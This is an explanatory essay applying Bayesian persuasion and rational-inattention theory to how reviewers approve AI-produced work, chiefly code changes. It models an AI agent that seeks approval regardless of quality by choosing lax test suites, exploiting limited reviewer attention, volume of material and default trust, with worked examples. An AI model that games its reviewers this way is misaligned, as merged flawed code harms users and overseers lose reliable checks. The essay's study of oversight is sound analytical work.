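# Persuading reviewers with limited attention: volume, complexity and the review of AI output

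## A sender, a reviewer and a decision to approve

Much of what AI systems now produce goes to a reviewer who has to approve or reject it but can rarely read all of it. A sender who wants approval can influence the reviewer through how much it submits, how hard the material is to read and the order in which it appears. Economists developed a theory of this kind of influence with prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople in mind. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which distinguishes it from paying people, threatening them or making the task easier.

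Suppose an AI coding agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, with a description and some test results. A reviewer looks at what the agent supplied and either merges the change or rejects it. We assume the agent wants the change merged whatever its quality, while the reviewer wants to merge it only if it is sound, meaning it does its job and breaks nothing else.

### The model

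Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gave the theory its standard form. The *state* is what the reviewer does not know, here whether the change is sound or unsound. She and the sender start from the same *prior*, the probability that the change is sound before anyone has examined it. The sender then chooses a *signal*, which means a whole procedure for producing evidence rather than a single message. The procedure fixes how likely each result is in each state. A test suite is a signal, and "all tests pass" is one of its results. The reviewer sees the procedure and its result, updates her prior to a *posterior* by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that is best for her given that posterior.

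The sender also *commits*. It settles on the procedure in advance and cannot doctor or bury the result afterwards.

Bayes' rule requires the reviewer's average posterior, weighted by the probability of each result the procedure might give, to equal her prior. If she expected a test to leave her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. For every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some procedure produces it, so the sender's problem is to choose one of these distributions.

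### From 0.3 to 0.6

Suppose approving a sound change is worth 1 to the reviewer, approving an unsound one is worth −1, and rejecting is worth 0. The prior probability that the change is sound is 0.3, and reading takes no effort. If she believes the change is sound with probability p, approving is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to her, so she approves when p is at least 0.5. At the prior, approving is worth −0.4, so her default, if she learns nothing more, is to reject.

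She therefore approves no changes if the agent shows her nothing useful, and 30 percent of them if it reveals the truth about every change.

It can do better with a test suite that passes every sound change and three in seven unsound ones. Out of 100 changes, 30 are sound and pass. Of the 70 unsound ones, 30 pass and 40 fail. A reviewer who sees a pass knows that half of the 60 passing changes are sound, so her posterior is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and she approves. (In the model, she breaks ties in the sender's favour. If she didn't, a very slightly stricter suite would do.) A reviewer who sees a failure knows that the change is unsound. The posteriors average to the prior, as they must: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

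| What the agent shows | Approved, per 100 | Unsound among those approved | Reviewer's payoff per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The truth about every change | 30 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Results of the chosen suite | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Nobody has told the reviewer anything false. The change did pass, the suite is the one the agent named, and she knows how many unsound changes get through it. The agent gains because her decision switches from reject to approve only when her belief that the change is sound reaches 0.5. Lowering that belief from 0.3 to 0 does the agent no harm, since she was going to reject anyway, while raising it to 0.5 gets the change merged. The agent therefore does best when bad news is as bad as possible, which lets it occur less often, and good news is just good enough for her to approve.

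The approval rate cannot exceed 0.6, because she approves only when at least half of the changes that look like this one are sound, and only 30 of the 100 are. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) treats an AI as the sender and a human as the receiver, and proves the same cap for a reader who judges many yes-or-no items at once. On each item, the AI can get its preferred answer with at most twice the prior probability, when that prior is below one half. The doubling depends on the stakes. If the reviewer's loss from a bad merge were 9 instead of 1, she would need a posterior of 0.9, and the ceiling would drop to 0.3/0.9, or one third, which is only slightly better for the agent than the 0.3 it would get by telling her everything.

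As the last column of the table shows, the reviewer gains nothing from the tests. She reads accurate results and interprets them perfectly, but the 30 good merges and the 30 bad ones cancel, so she does no better than if she had rejected every change unread. This happens because the agent chose the test suite to maximize approvals. If she expected any gain from approving changes that pass, the agent could loosen the suite slightly and get more of them approved. Under full disclosure, she would gain 0.3 more per change.

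Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a judge and a prosecutor. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, but her threshold for convicting is also 0.5. Again, 30 percent of defendants are guilty and she convicts 60 percent. With the investigation, she gets 70 percent of verdicts right, the same share as if she acquitted everyone.

Submitting several items at once doesn't by itself make the reader better off. Yachbes and Tardos show that when the items are statistically independent, the sender's best procedure again leaves the reader exactly as well off as if she had relied on her prior. When the items are correlated, that procedure can leave her better off, but by at most half of what she would have scored alone.

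Charging the sender for evidence does not help the judge either, at least in this example. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, rework the courtroom case with a charge on the prosecutor proportional to how much uncertainty his investigation removes. At a moderate charge, conclusive proof of innocence becomes too expensive to produce, and convictions fall from 60 to 43 percent. At a high charge, he doesn't investigate and gets no convictions. The judge's payoff is the same throughout. Lowering the charge therefore helps only the sender here, although the same paper shows that in other set-ups the receiver can gain or lose.

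### What commitment is worth

The result depends heavily on commitment, as the code example shows. Suppose the agent knows whether its change is sound and can write anything without penalty, a situation economists call *cheap talk*. It would then write "this change is sound" about every change, the reviewer would learn nothing from the claim, and the approval rate would fall to zero. Suppose instead that the agent can stay silent but cannot lie, and can prove that a sound change is sound. Sound changes then arrive with proof, the reviewer infers that the rest are unsound, and the approval rate is 0.3. The rate reaches 0.6 only if the agent can commit in advance to a procedure that lets some unsound changes through with the sound ones.

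Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, no other form of communication gives the sender more than the one they study. So 0.6 is an upper bound if the reader correctly handles everything she receives.

They also argue that the assumption is more realistic than it looks. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies have to register a trial's design before they enrol anyone. The sender can even withhold some results, provided that what it reports is verifiable and the receiver knows which procedure it ran, because she will then take the gaps into account. A test suite that the repository runs automatically, posting every result, comes fairly close to meeting the assumption. Tests that the agent wrote and ran itself fall much further short, unless the reviewer can tell how lax they are. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian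 Persuasion* (2025) studies an intermediate case, in which the receiver doesn't know the procedure at the start and learns it over repeated rounds. A maintainer who has merged fifty changes from the same agent is in roughly that position.

### Decisions of this form

Merging code fits the model best. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners and describe reviewers' attention as a limited project resource. They point out that an AI-authored pull request can have a polished description and generated tests but still leave the reviewer unsure about edge cases or who will maintain the code. It is also plausible that reviewers reject by default. Respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-authored change than from a human one if doubts remained, though these are self-reports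 rather than observed behavior.

Real test results can also be true but only partly informative. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. METR concluded that maintainers would decline roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after it allowed for how often they decline human work of known quality. Some of the declined changes had no fault worse than poor style, and the agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Nobody had designed the tests to make the agents look good, but a maintainer who knew only that a change had passed would still have been in about the same position as the reviewer in the example.

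The same structure applies when an agent asks permission to act, say to delete some files or send a payment, but the agent may also decide whether to ask. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or spends resources to oversee it. She cannot override an action the AI took without asking. The sender therefore influences which decisions reach the reviewer, which has no counterpart in the courtroom.

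People who rate a chatbot's answers are also approving or rejecting, and developers train models on those ratings, so training rewards approval. A safety report leads to the same kind of decision, but more slowly. The developer chooses which evaluations to run and how to present them, and a board or regulator decides whether to release the system. The closest of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples is the drug trial, except that a developer who has registered no plan can run the evaluations first and then choose which to report.

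### Where the fit is loose

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system commits to anything. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that a language model giving advice cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify, so cheap talk is the right framework. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) raises a similar objection for open-ended conversation and addresses it by having the model state its own disclosure scheme as it talks. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues instead that Bayesian persuasion is the closer match, because training on human ratings shapes a model's text into a signal that wins approval. Training does settle a model's habits before the reviewer sees any output, which partly supports this view. But commitment also requires the reviewer to know what the procedure is, and a pull request doesn't come with a description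 of the model's habits.

A second doubt is whether the system has a fixed goal. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by showing language models a number between 0 and 1 and telling them that they would earn most if the reader's guess landed a set distance above it. A strategic sender would reveal only a coarse interval containing the number, and at the largest distance tested, 0.12, there can be at most two such intervals in theory. The models mostly reported the number with the distance added, which any reader can subtract. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, their messages averaged about 0.82 at that distance, against 0.18 for the most informative strategic play. (The averages exclude one of the eight models, which too often broke the required format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff hardly changed the results. Yet when the prompt gave the number of intervals, the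 models built for reasoning could often state a correct interval, so they had an ability they weren't using unprompted. It would be rash to apply these findings to agents that developers have trained on whether people accept their work, because a guessing game with one number is very different from work on a code base.

Much of the arithmetic holds even if the sender isn't scheming. A suite that passes three of every seven unsound changes produces the same posteriors whether the agent picked it on purpose, training favoured it, or somebody wrote it in a hurry. But a sender with a stake in approval will tend to choose a suite that passes too much, while an indifferent sender might just as easily choose one that is too strict.

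### A reader for whom reading is free

The stranger assumption is that the reviewer takes in every signal completely and without effort, including that this test suite passes three in every seven unsound changes. To know that about a real suite, she would have to read the tests and think about what they miss.

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic reason for doubting that anyone reads like this. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints, he observes that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, and that information likewise consumes its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He adds that most of the burden falls on the recipient, so it isn't enough to count the resources used to produce and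 send information. He also passes on his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which gives a slow reader time to find the flaw in a fast argument. Code reviewers also ration their attention. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 57 percent of developers reported choosing which concerns to pursue within a single pull request.

In the baseline calculation, the agent's best suite left the reviewer with an expected gain of exactly zero. If checking the result takes even a minute that she would rather spend elsewhere, she does better to reject it unread, and the agent's approvals fall from 60 in 100 to none. To get her to read it, the agent has to offer her some expected gain. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, begin from Simon's remark and assume that the receiver must spend effort to process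 what the sender discloses. The sender's choice of what to disclose therefore affects how closely the receiver looks as well as what she concludes.

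## What it means for attention to be limited

What a sender can gain from a reviewer's limited attention depends on why that attention is limited. A reviewer may approve a bad change because she has no time left that day, or because she judged that reading it properly wasn't worth the effort. If bad merges had worse consequences, the reviewer who was saving effort would read more closely, but the reviewer with no time left could not.

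Economists mostly model limited attention in four ways. In the first, the reviewer can process only a fixed amount of information. In the second, each unit of information takes her effort to process. In the third, she can check only a certain number of items. In the fourth, her chance of understanding a submission depends on both her effort and the sender's.

### Measuring information

A capacity or a unit cost requires some measure of how much a person has learned, and economists borrow theirs from information theory. An event with probability P carries a surprise of −ln P, where ln is the natural logarithm. A certain event carries none, and rarer events carry more. *Entropy* is the average surprise over everything that might turn out to be true. If a change is sound with probability p, the entropy is

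H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

in units called *nats*. It peaks at 0.693 nats when p is 0.5. That amount is also one *bit*, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At p = 0.3 the entropy is 0.611 nats, and at p = 0.9 it is only 0.325, because the reviewer is already fairly sure.

*Mutual information* is the entropy before reading minus the average entropy afterwards. In the earlier example of the lax test suite, the reviewer's prior was 0.3. A failure, which happens 40 percent of the time, removes all her uncertainty. A pass moves her belief to 0.5, which leaves her less certain than before. The average entropy afterwards is 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416 nats, so the suite conveys 0.611 − 0.416 = 0.195 nats, about a third of what she would gain from learning the full truth.

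### A cost for each unit

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines the *unit cost* of information, written λ, as the payoff a person gives up for each unit she acquires. With the payoffs used so far (1 for a good merge, −1 for a bad one, 0 for rejecting), a λ of 0.3 means that she gives up 0.3 of the value of one good merge for each nat. *Rational inattention* is the assumption that she chooses what to learn by weighing this cost against the benefit.

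Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out how such a person decides. She never pays to tell apart two findings that lead to the same decision. Only two numbers then matter: s, the probability that she approves a sound change, and u, the probability that she approves an unsound one. Her overall approval rate is q = ps + (1 − p)u, and she chooses s and u to maximise

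ps − (1 − p)u − λ[H(q) − pH(s) − (1 − p)H(u)].

The bracket is the mutual information between the state of the change and her decision. Setting the derivatives with respect to s and u to zero gives the choice rule:

s/(1 − s) = e^(1/λ) × q/(1 − q)

u/(1 − u) = e^(−1/λ) × q/(1 − q)

The reviewer's odds of approving a change are her overall odds of approving, multiplied by e^(1/λ) if the change is sound and divided by the same factor if it is not. Here λ measures how much effort attention takes. When λ is small, the factor is very large and she rarely makes a mistake. When λ is large, the factor is close to 1 and her decision depends little on whether the change is sound.

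The overall rate q must also be consistent with s and u. Solving for it gives q = (p(K + 1) − 1)/(K − 1), where K = e^(1/λ). By Bayes' rule, she then assigns probability K/(K + 1) to a change being sound if she approves it, and 1/(K + 1) if she rejects it.

If the reviewer's prior p is at least K/(K + 1), or equivalently if K ≤ p/(1 − p), no reading is worth the attention it takes, and she approves everything unread. Likewise, she rejects everything unread when K ≤ (1 − p)/p.

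Suppose the prior is 0.9. Then p/(1 − p) is 9, and she stops reading once λ reaches 1/ln 9, or about 0.455 per nat. For smaller values of λ, her decisions are as follows.

| Cost per nat | Nats acquired | Sound changes approved | Unsound changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | almost 100% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 0.285 | 99.9% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 99.7% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0.057 | 99.8% | 74% |
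| 0.455 or more | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a cost of 0.3, the reviewer does read the changes, but she still approves about a third of the unsound ones. Almost all her errors are of this kind because she approves by default. Compared with approving everything unread, reading raises her expected payoff by 0.066 per change, before subtracting 0.053 for the effort. Catching more of the unsound changes would take more effort than it was worth to her, though it might be worth it to the software's users.

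The point at which she stops reading depends heavily on trust. With a prior of 0.8, she would keep reading until the cost reached 0.72. A record of good work that raises her prior from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore makes her stop much sooner. This holds even if her prior is wrong. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) point out in *Rational Inattention* that a wrong prior does extra harm because it distorts what people choose to look at as well as what they conclude.

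Real changes also differ in how good or bad they are. In an example from the same review, an employer learning about a job applicant of unknown quality rarely makes a terrible hire or misses an excellent one, and most of her mistakes concern borderline applicants. If code review worked the same way, the worst changes would seldom get through. But the example assumes that the employer can direct her effort at whatever question matters most, which for a code reviewer might be whether a change would do serious damage.

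The entropy cost rests on the same assumption. Matějka and McKay justify it by imagining someone who pays for each yes-or-no question she asks, so her cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. This justification applies to a person who can ask anything and picks her questions well. Maćkowiak and colleagues contrast her with a prospector who has to drill a well to find out about oil. The exact form of the choice rule also depends on entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to other rules.

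### A fixed capacity

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) started this literature with a limit on attention instead of a cost. In its model, people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity, so the mutual information between observations and actions is at most some number C, however much is at stake.

For a single decision, the two models can predict the same choices. A reviewer with a capacity of 0.175 nats per change and a prior of 0.9 makes exactly the choices in the 0.3 row of the table. In effect, the limit creates a cost, which Matějka and McKay call the shadow cost of information.

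The two reviewers respond differently when the stakes change. Suppose a good merge is now worth 2 and a bad one −2. For the reviewer whose payoff falls by λ with each nat of information she uses, this is equivalent to halving λ to 0.15, and the share of unsound changes she approves drops from 32 percent to about 1 percent. The reviewer with a fixed capacity still approves 32 percent, because she was already using all of it.

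She also never approves a change unread while she has spare capacity, because even a little information is worth having when her attention would otherwise go unused. Other work limits how much she reads. If twenty changes share one afternoon's capacity, extra attention to one leaves less for the other nineteen. Under a constant unit cost, by contrast, the number of changes in the queue does not affect how she treats each one.

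Psychological evidence offers some support for a shared pool of attention, though not for a single channel. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) describes an experiment by Kahneman in which people worked on two tasks at once and earned nothing from either unless they performed the primary one perfectly. They gave the primary task all the attention it needed and the other whatever was left from second to second. In an older study, participants could not follow two passages of prose played to different ears, but had little trouble with one passage at double speed. In hearing, at least, the number of separate streams seems to matter more than the total rate of information. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz conclude that attention is a series of limits at different stages of processing, although they think treating it as one resource is often good enough for economics.

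### A fixed number of items

Neither of these models represents pages or files. Suppose instead that a reviewer has time to check five files properly, and a change touches 40 files, one of which contains a fault. If she picks files at random, she has a one in eight chance of finding the fault. If the change touches 80 files and still has one fault, her chance falls to one in sixteen.

With an entropy cost, the extra 40 files would make no difference. Dean and Neligh (2018) explain in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* that behaviour under that cost stays the same when one adds or removes possibilities that don't affect the payoffs. Learning whether the change is sound takes the reviewer the same effort for 40 files as for 80. So if volume influences readers, the explanation has to come from a model in which the reviewer must search for what matters, or in which sorting the relevant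 from the irrelevant also takes effort.

Models with countable items often let the reader choose how many to examine, with more items taking more effort. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) mentions a courtroom version in which a judge decides which pieces of evidence the jury may consider, and the jurors then choose some of those to examine. In both cases, the reader either checks an item or skips it, and can't save effort by checking only part of it. This is unrealistic for a long file but about right for a test she can run or not run.

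### Learning the state or decoding the message

Models of limited attention differ in what takes the reviewer effort to learn. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, it is the state, which here means whether the change is sound. In Bloedel and Segal's model, it is which message the sender sent. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, their model better describes someone processing available data, while Bloedel and Segal's better describes someone deciphering what another person has told her.

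The lax test suite shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose both kinds of attention are measured by entropy, with the prior again at 0.3. The suite's result provides 0.195 nats of information about the change, as calculated above. But the result is "pass" 60 percent of the time and "fail" otherwise, so learning for certain which one it was takes H(0.6) = 0.673 nats. For a perfectly accurate suite, both figures are 0.611 nats, because the result always matches the state. Replacing the accurate suite with the lax one therefore reduces the attention a full reading requires if we count what the reviewer learns about the state, but increases it if we count what she needs to decode the message. A theorem that assumes one of these measures may not hold under the other.

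In both of these models, the reviewer can learn no more than the sender's material contains. But in Matějka and McKay's model she can investigate the change however she likes, and with a prior of 0.3 she would do so at any cost below about 1.18 per nat. If the lax suite were her only source, she would leave its results unread, as in the earlier example.

### Understanding as joint work

A reader's effort achieves more when the writer also makes an effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (2005) model this in *Modes of Communication*. If the writer puts in effort x and the reader puts in effort y, both between 0 and 1, the reader understands with probability xy. If either makes no effort, the reader will not understand.

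Their example is a thirty-page proof of a new theorem. A reader with one minute, or with little mathematics, gets no help from the text and can judge only whether the author seems able and honest. The more time and skill she has, and the more carefully the author drafts the proof, the more it becomes evidence she can check. So how verifiable a document is depends partly on who reads it and how much effort the reader and author put in.

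Suppose that an agent gets 1 from approval whatever the quality of its change and doesn't know whether the change is sound, while the reviewer has the usual payoffs. If her prior p that the change is sound is below 0.5, she approves only changes she has understood and found to be sound. This happens with probability xyp, where x is the agent's effort and y is the reviewer's. Each side raises its effort until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain, which is yp for the agent and xp for the reviewer. If, for example, the marginal cost of effort is the square of the effort, both choose an effort equal to p. With a prior of 0.49, the reviewer then understands 24 percent of the changes she receives, and her payoff after subtracting the cost of effort is about 0.078 per change.

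Halving the agent's gain from approval lowers its effort from 0.49 to 0.31. The reviewer's effort also falls, from 0.49 to 0.39, even though her own stakes have not changed, because she gains less from reading a worse explanation. The chance that she understands falls by half. There is also always an equilibrium in which neither side tries, since there is no point in writing clearly for someone who isn't reading, or in reading something incomprehensible.

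Once the prior rises above 0.5, the reviewer approves by default, so explaining can only hurt the agent by helping her discover that a change is unsound. The agent stops explaining, the reviewer stops reading, and every change goes through. At a prior of 0.51 her payoff is 0.02, roughly a quarter of what it was at 0.49, even though the changes are slightly better on average. Dewatripont and Tirole prove more generally that closer alignment between the two sides can harm the receiver but always benefits the sender.

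They also identify an exception for reviewers who have to implement a proposal or defend it to a board. Such a reviewer needs to understand the proposal, so the sender has a reason to explain it however much she trusts the sender. A reviewer who only has to say yes or no can approve a proposal without understanding it. A maintainer who will have to extend the code herself is closer to the reviewer who has to implement a proposal than a maintainer who only merges the code.

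Some models include the receiver's effort but not the sender's. In *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025), the receiver's effort is the probability that she takes in the information at all. The sender influences that effort through how much the information is worth to the receiver, and the model does not include clarity of writing.

### Inattention that nobody planned

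The rationally inattentive reviewer knows how reliable her own reviews are. At a prior of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, about 3.4 percent of the changes she approves are unsound. She expects exactly that rate, though she can't tell which changes are the unsound ones.

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz say that people allocate most of their attention automatically and often without awareness, partly in response to how things look or sound and partly through feelings such as boredom and curiosity. A reader whose attention drifted past a warning doesn't consider that she might have missed one.

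*Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017) models a person with limited attention as acting on a weighted average of a fact's true value and its default value, the one that comes to mind without thinking. The weight on the true value, m, is 1 for full attention and 0 for none. Many of the studies Gabaix collects concern charges that buyers tend to overlook, such as a tax added to the listed price. The average m across the studies is 0.44. With that m, someone buying an item that costs $100 plus $10 tax acts as though the total were $104.40. People are more attentive when the overlooked charge is large relative to the price.

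A rational buyer who hadn't looked up the tax would assume the usual rate, and would be about right on average. The buyer in this example assumes the tax is zero. If a reviewer likewise assumes that the parts of a submission she hasn't read contain no problems, the submission looks better to her the more of it she leaves unread. A rational reviewer who left more unread would become more cautious, or at least no more confident.

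People don't always divide their attention as they planned. *Planned vs. Actual Attention* asked subjects how they would divide their time between two games, then used an eye-tracker to record where they looked while playing both without a time limit. The planned and actual divisions differed, and in most of the games examined, the time a player spent affected the strategy she chose.

### Experiments on the rational model

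These theories are hard to test because an approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, gives the example of a shopper who picks an orange over an apple. She may prefer the orange, or she may not have seen the apple. He recommends collecting data on how often people choose each action in each true state of the world, which researchers can do in a laboratory by setting the state themselves and repeating the decision many times. For code review, the equivalent would be to plant changes of known quality and count how often reviewers approve them.

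Dean and Neligh ran four experiments of this type. Subjects saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They knew the prior probabilities, had no time limit and paid nothing to look. They could have counted the balls, so their errors show how much they minded the effort.

They first tested whether attention responds to the decision at all. If errors came only from fixed noise or changing tastes, adding an option could never make people choose an existing option more often. Subjects did choose an existing option more often when a new one was added. Rational inattention allows this because the new option may give people a reason to find out the state, and they may then learn that an existing option is better.

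Another experiment, with two states and two actions, varied the reward for a correct answer to test whether any information cost, entropy or otherwise, could explain a person's choices. The choices of 81 percent of subjects showed no significant violation, though Dean and Neligh admit that this set-up is not a demanding test. The implied costs differed widely between people, so a single threshold such as 0.455 would not describe a whole team of reviewers.

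The entropy version did less well. Subjects responded to higher rewards, but typically less than it predicts, so the fall from 32 percent to 1 percent when the stakes doubled is probably too optimistic. Entropy also implies that a person who keeps reading ends up with one of the same two beliefs whatever her prior was, which is why the formulas K/(K + 1) and 1/(K + 1) don't contain p. When Dean and Neligh varied the priors, the evidence on this was mixed, although they found little sign that subjects ignored the prior altogether.

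The entropy cost failed most clearly to capture how hard it is to tell two states apart. Subjects were better at distinguishing 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, even when the payoffs were identical. An entropy cost treats both pairs as equally hard to distinguish, a problem that *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) also discusses. The costs that fitted the data best made similar states harder to tell apart and allowed for a weaker response to incentives.

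Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that entropy fits the ball-counting experiments poorly because subjects have to look at the screen and cannot ask a knowledgeable person which colour is more common. They expect the rational model to work best for repeated decisions with plenty of information, and worst for quick, unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who can run her own tests and query the code is closer to the favourable case. A reviewer searching a long diff for one wrong character is in much the same position as the subjects counting balls.

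*Rational Inattention in Games* (Almog and Martin, 2024) added a sender, which the ball experiments lacked. A fully informed seller made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer, who had to make a mental effort to work out what the item was worth. When the experimenters raised the seller's payoff from not selling, sellers asked the high price more often, and buyers made fewer mistakes about items of a given value. The buyers seem to have attended more closely because they had more reason to. Again, the entropy cost could not fully explain the change, though another class of rational models could.

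People do worse when they have to work out how much the other side knows. The economist Spurlino found that players almost entirely ignored how much information their opponents had gathered. They responded sensibly once he told them how their opponents behaved, and he attributes their earlier failure to the difficulty of predicting what someone else has learned. A reviewer who has to guess how thoroughly an agent tested its own work faces a similar problem.

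## When a well-meaning sender should leave things out

Suppose the sender doesn't care about approval. It wants the reviewer to decide as she would if she understood everything, but it knows she won't read everything. Bloedel and Segal ask whether the sender should give the boss "all the details" or just an "executive summary".

### The argument for showing everything

The argument for full disclosure is that extra material cannot make a reviewer's decision worse if she makes the best use of what she has, because she can always ignore the extra material and do what she would have done without it.

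Economists call the first step *free disposal*. It assumes that ignoring something takes no effort, which is doubtful for a person who must read a paragraph to find out that it is irrelevant, but it holds in this section's models. In Bloedel and Segal's model, taking in a message requires effort to learn about the state and to keep track of any noise the sender has added. A message that reveals the state exactly has no noise, so the reviewer can learn the same things from it as from a vaguer message, with no more effort.

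The second step also holds if she is rational. The conclusion does not follow because "best" has changed its meaning. The reviewer weighs accuracy against her own effort, while this sender cares only about the decision. If the sender gives her everything, she may choose a way of reading that is a little less accurate but much less work. If the sender had made that way of reading impossible by leaving something out, she might have chosen one that took more work and was more accurate.

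### One issue or several

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, worked out when a sender can improve a reader's decision by withholding information. Their sender cares about the quality of the decision but not about the reader's effort, as a teacher may care about a student's results but not about how long she studied. They prove that full information is always optimal when there is only one issue, but that with more than one, the sender does better in some problems by leaving something out.

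An *issue* here is a dimension of the reader's belief. If a change is either sound or unsound, the probability that it is sound fully describes her belief, so there is one issue. With n possible states, she needs n − 1 numbers, so there are n − 1 issues. This is stricter than the everyday meaning. A single question with three possible answers counts as two issues, and two yes-or-no questions (does the change work, and is it secure?) count as three, because their answers combine into four possible states.

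With one issue, the reviewer can use information only to tell one state from the other, so she can't attend to the wrong thing. She will typically stop short of full attention, as the dissertation *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics* notes, but withholding material will not improve her decision. With several issues, she also chooses which distinctions to learn, and the sender may gain by removing one so that she attends to another. The theorem shows only that withholding helps in some problems with three or more states, not how common those problems are.

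### A teacher and a student

Lipnowski and colleagues (2022) solve a case with three states. A student takes an exam in which the right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). She may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of the distance between her answer and the right one. Her teacher decides what the lessons reveal about each question, and she knows his policy.

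Learning takes the reviewer effort, equal to a number κ times the sum of the squared changes in the probability she assigns to each answer. Suppose that the three answers are equally likely at the start.

Lipnowski and colleagues show that the student is willing to tell two messages apart when the squared difference between her answers is at least κ times the squared distance between the beliefs the messages produce. Her answers to a true statement and a false one differ by 2, so the squared difference is 4. The squared distance between the beliefs is 2, so she is willing to tell the two apart if κ is at most 2. Her answers to a true statement and an uncertain one differ by only 1, and the squared distance between the beliefs is again 2, so she is willing to tell them apart only if κ is at most 0.5.

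So if κ is between 0.5 and 2 and the teacher reveals every answer, the student learns only enough to rule out either "true" or "false". If she rules out "false", she puts a probability of two thirds on "true" and one third on "uncertain", and answers 2/3. Her average squared error is 0.222, compared with 0.667 if she had learned nothing.

The teacher can do better by *downplaying*, or presenting some true or false questions as uncertain. At κ = 0.8, he should do this to about 21 percent of them. When the student hears "uncertain", she now believes it with probability 0.71 and puts 0.15 on each of the other two answers. She still answers 0, but her belief is now closer to certainty that the answer is "true". The squared distance has fallen from 2 to 1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the squared difference between the two answers. This makes it just worthwhile for her to tell all three messages apart.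 She gets the disguised questions wrong and the rest right, and her average error falls to 0.138.

When κ is higher, the teacher should *exaggerate* instead, presenting uncertain questions as true or false.

| Effort cost κ | What the teacher should do | Average squared error | Error if he reveals everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Reveal every answer | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Present 21% of true and false questions as uncertain | 0.138 | 0.222 |
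| 1.0 | Present every uncertain question as false | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 1.8 | Present 79% of uncertain questions as false and the rest as true | 0.205 | 0.222 |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps | 0.667 | 0.667 |

(By symmetry, "true" and "false" could change places in the third and fourth rows.)

With these starting beliefs, the switch happens abruptly at κ = 6/7, or about 0.86. Just before it, the student is wrong by a full point on one question in six. Just after it, she answers −0.5 to everything the teacher calls false, so she is wrong by half a point on two questions in three. The average squared error is one sixth in both cases.

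It is not obvious that anyone would want a well-meaning agent to help a code reviewer by downplaying, which would mean labeling some changes "unclear" when it knows they are broken. Downplaying comes out better in the calculation because otherwise the reviewer would never distinguish unclear changes from the others at all. But if she didn't know the agent's policy, the agent would have misled her.

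The teacher also has to know κ quite precisely. His plan for κ = 0.8 makes full attention only just worthwhile, so a student who minds effort slightly more will stop separating the uncertain questions from the rest. Under that plan, a student with κ = 1 would have an average error of 0.387, compared with 0.222 if he had revealed everything. He could leave a safety margin by hiding more, but the student he had in mind would then do somewhat worse. Dean and Neligh found that people vary widely in how much they mind the effort of attention, so one policy for a whole team of reviewers could easily do more harm than good.

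### Plain recommendations for clear cases

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, study a sender and a reviewer who agree about which changes to approve, but the reviewer must spend effort to take in the sender's message. Approving a change has a positive or negative value to the reviewer, and rejecting it is worth 0. A change has high stakes if the value of approving it is far from 0, since a wrong decision then loses a lot. The sender does best to merge high-stakes changes with intermediate-stakes ones and describe low-stakes ones in full. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, says more simply that the sender gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the reviewer learn for herself.

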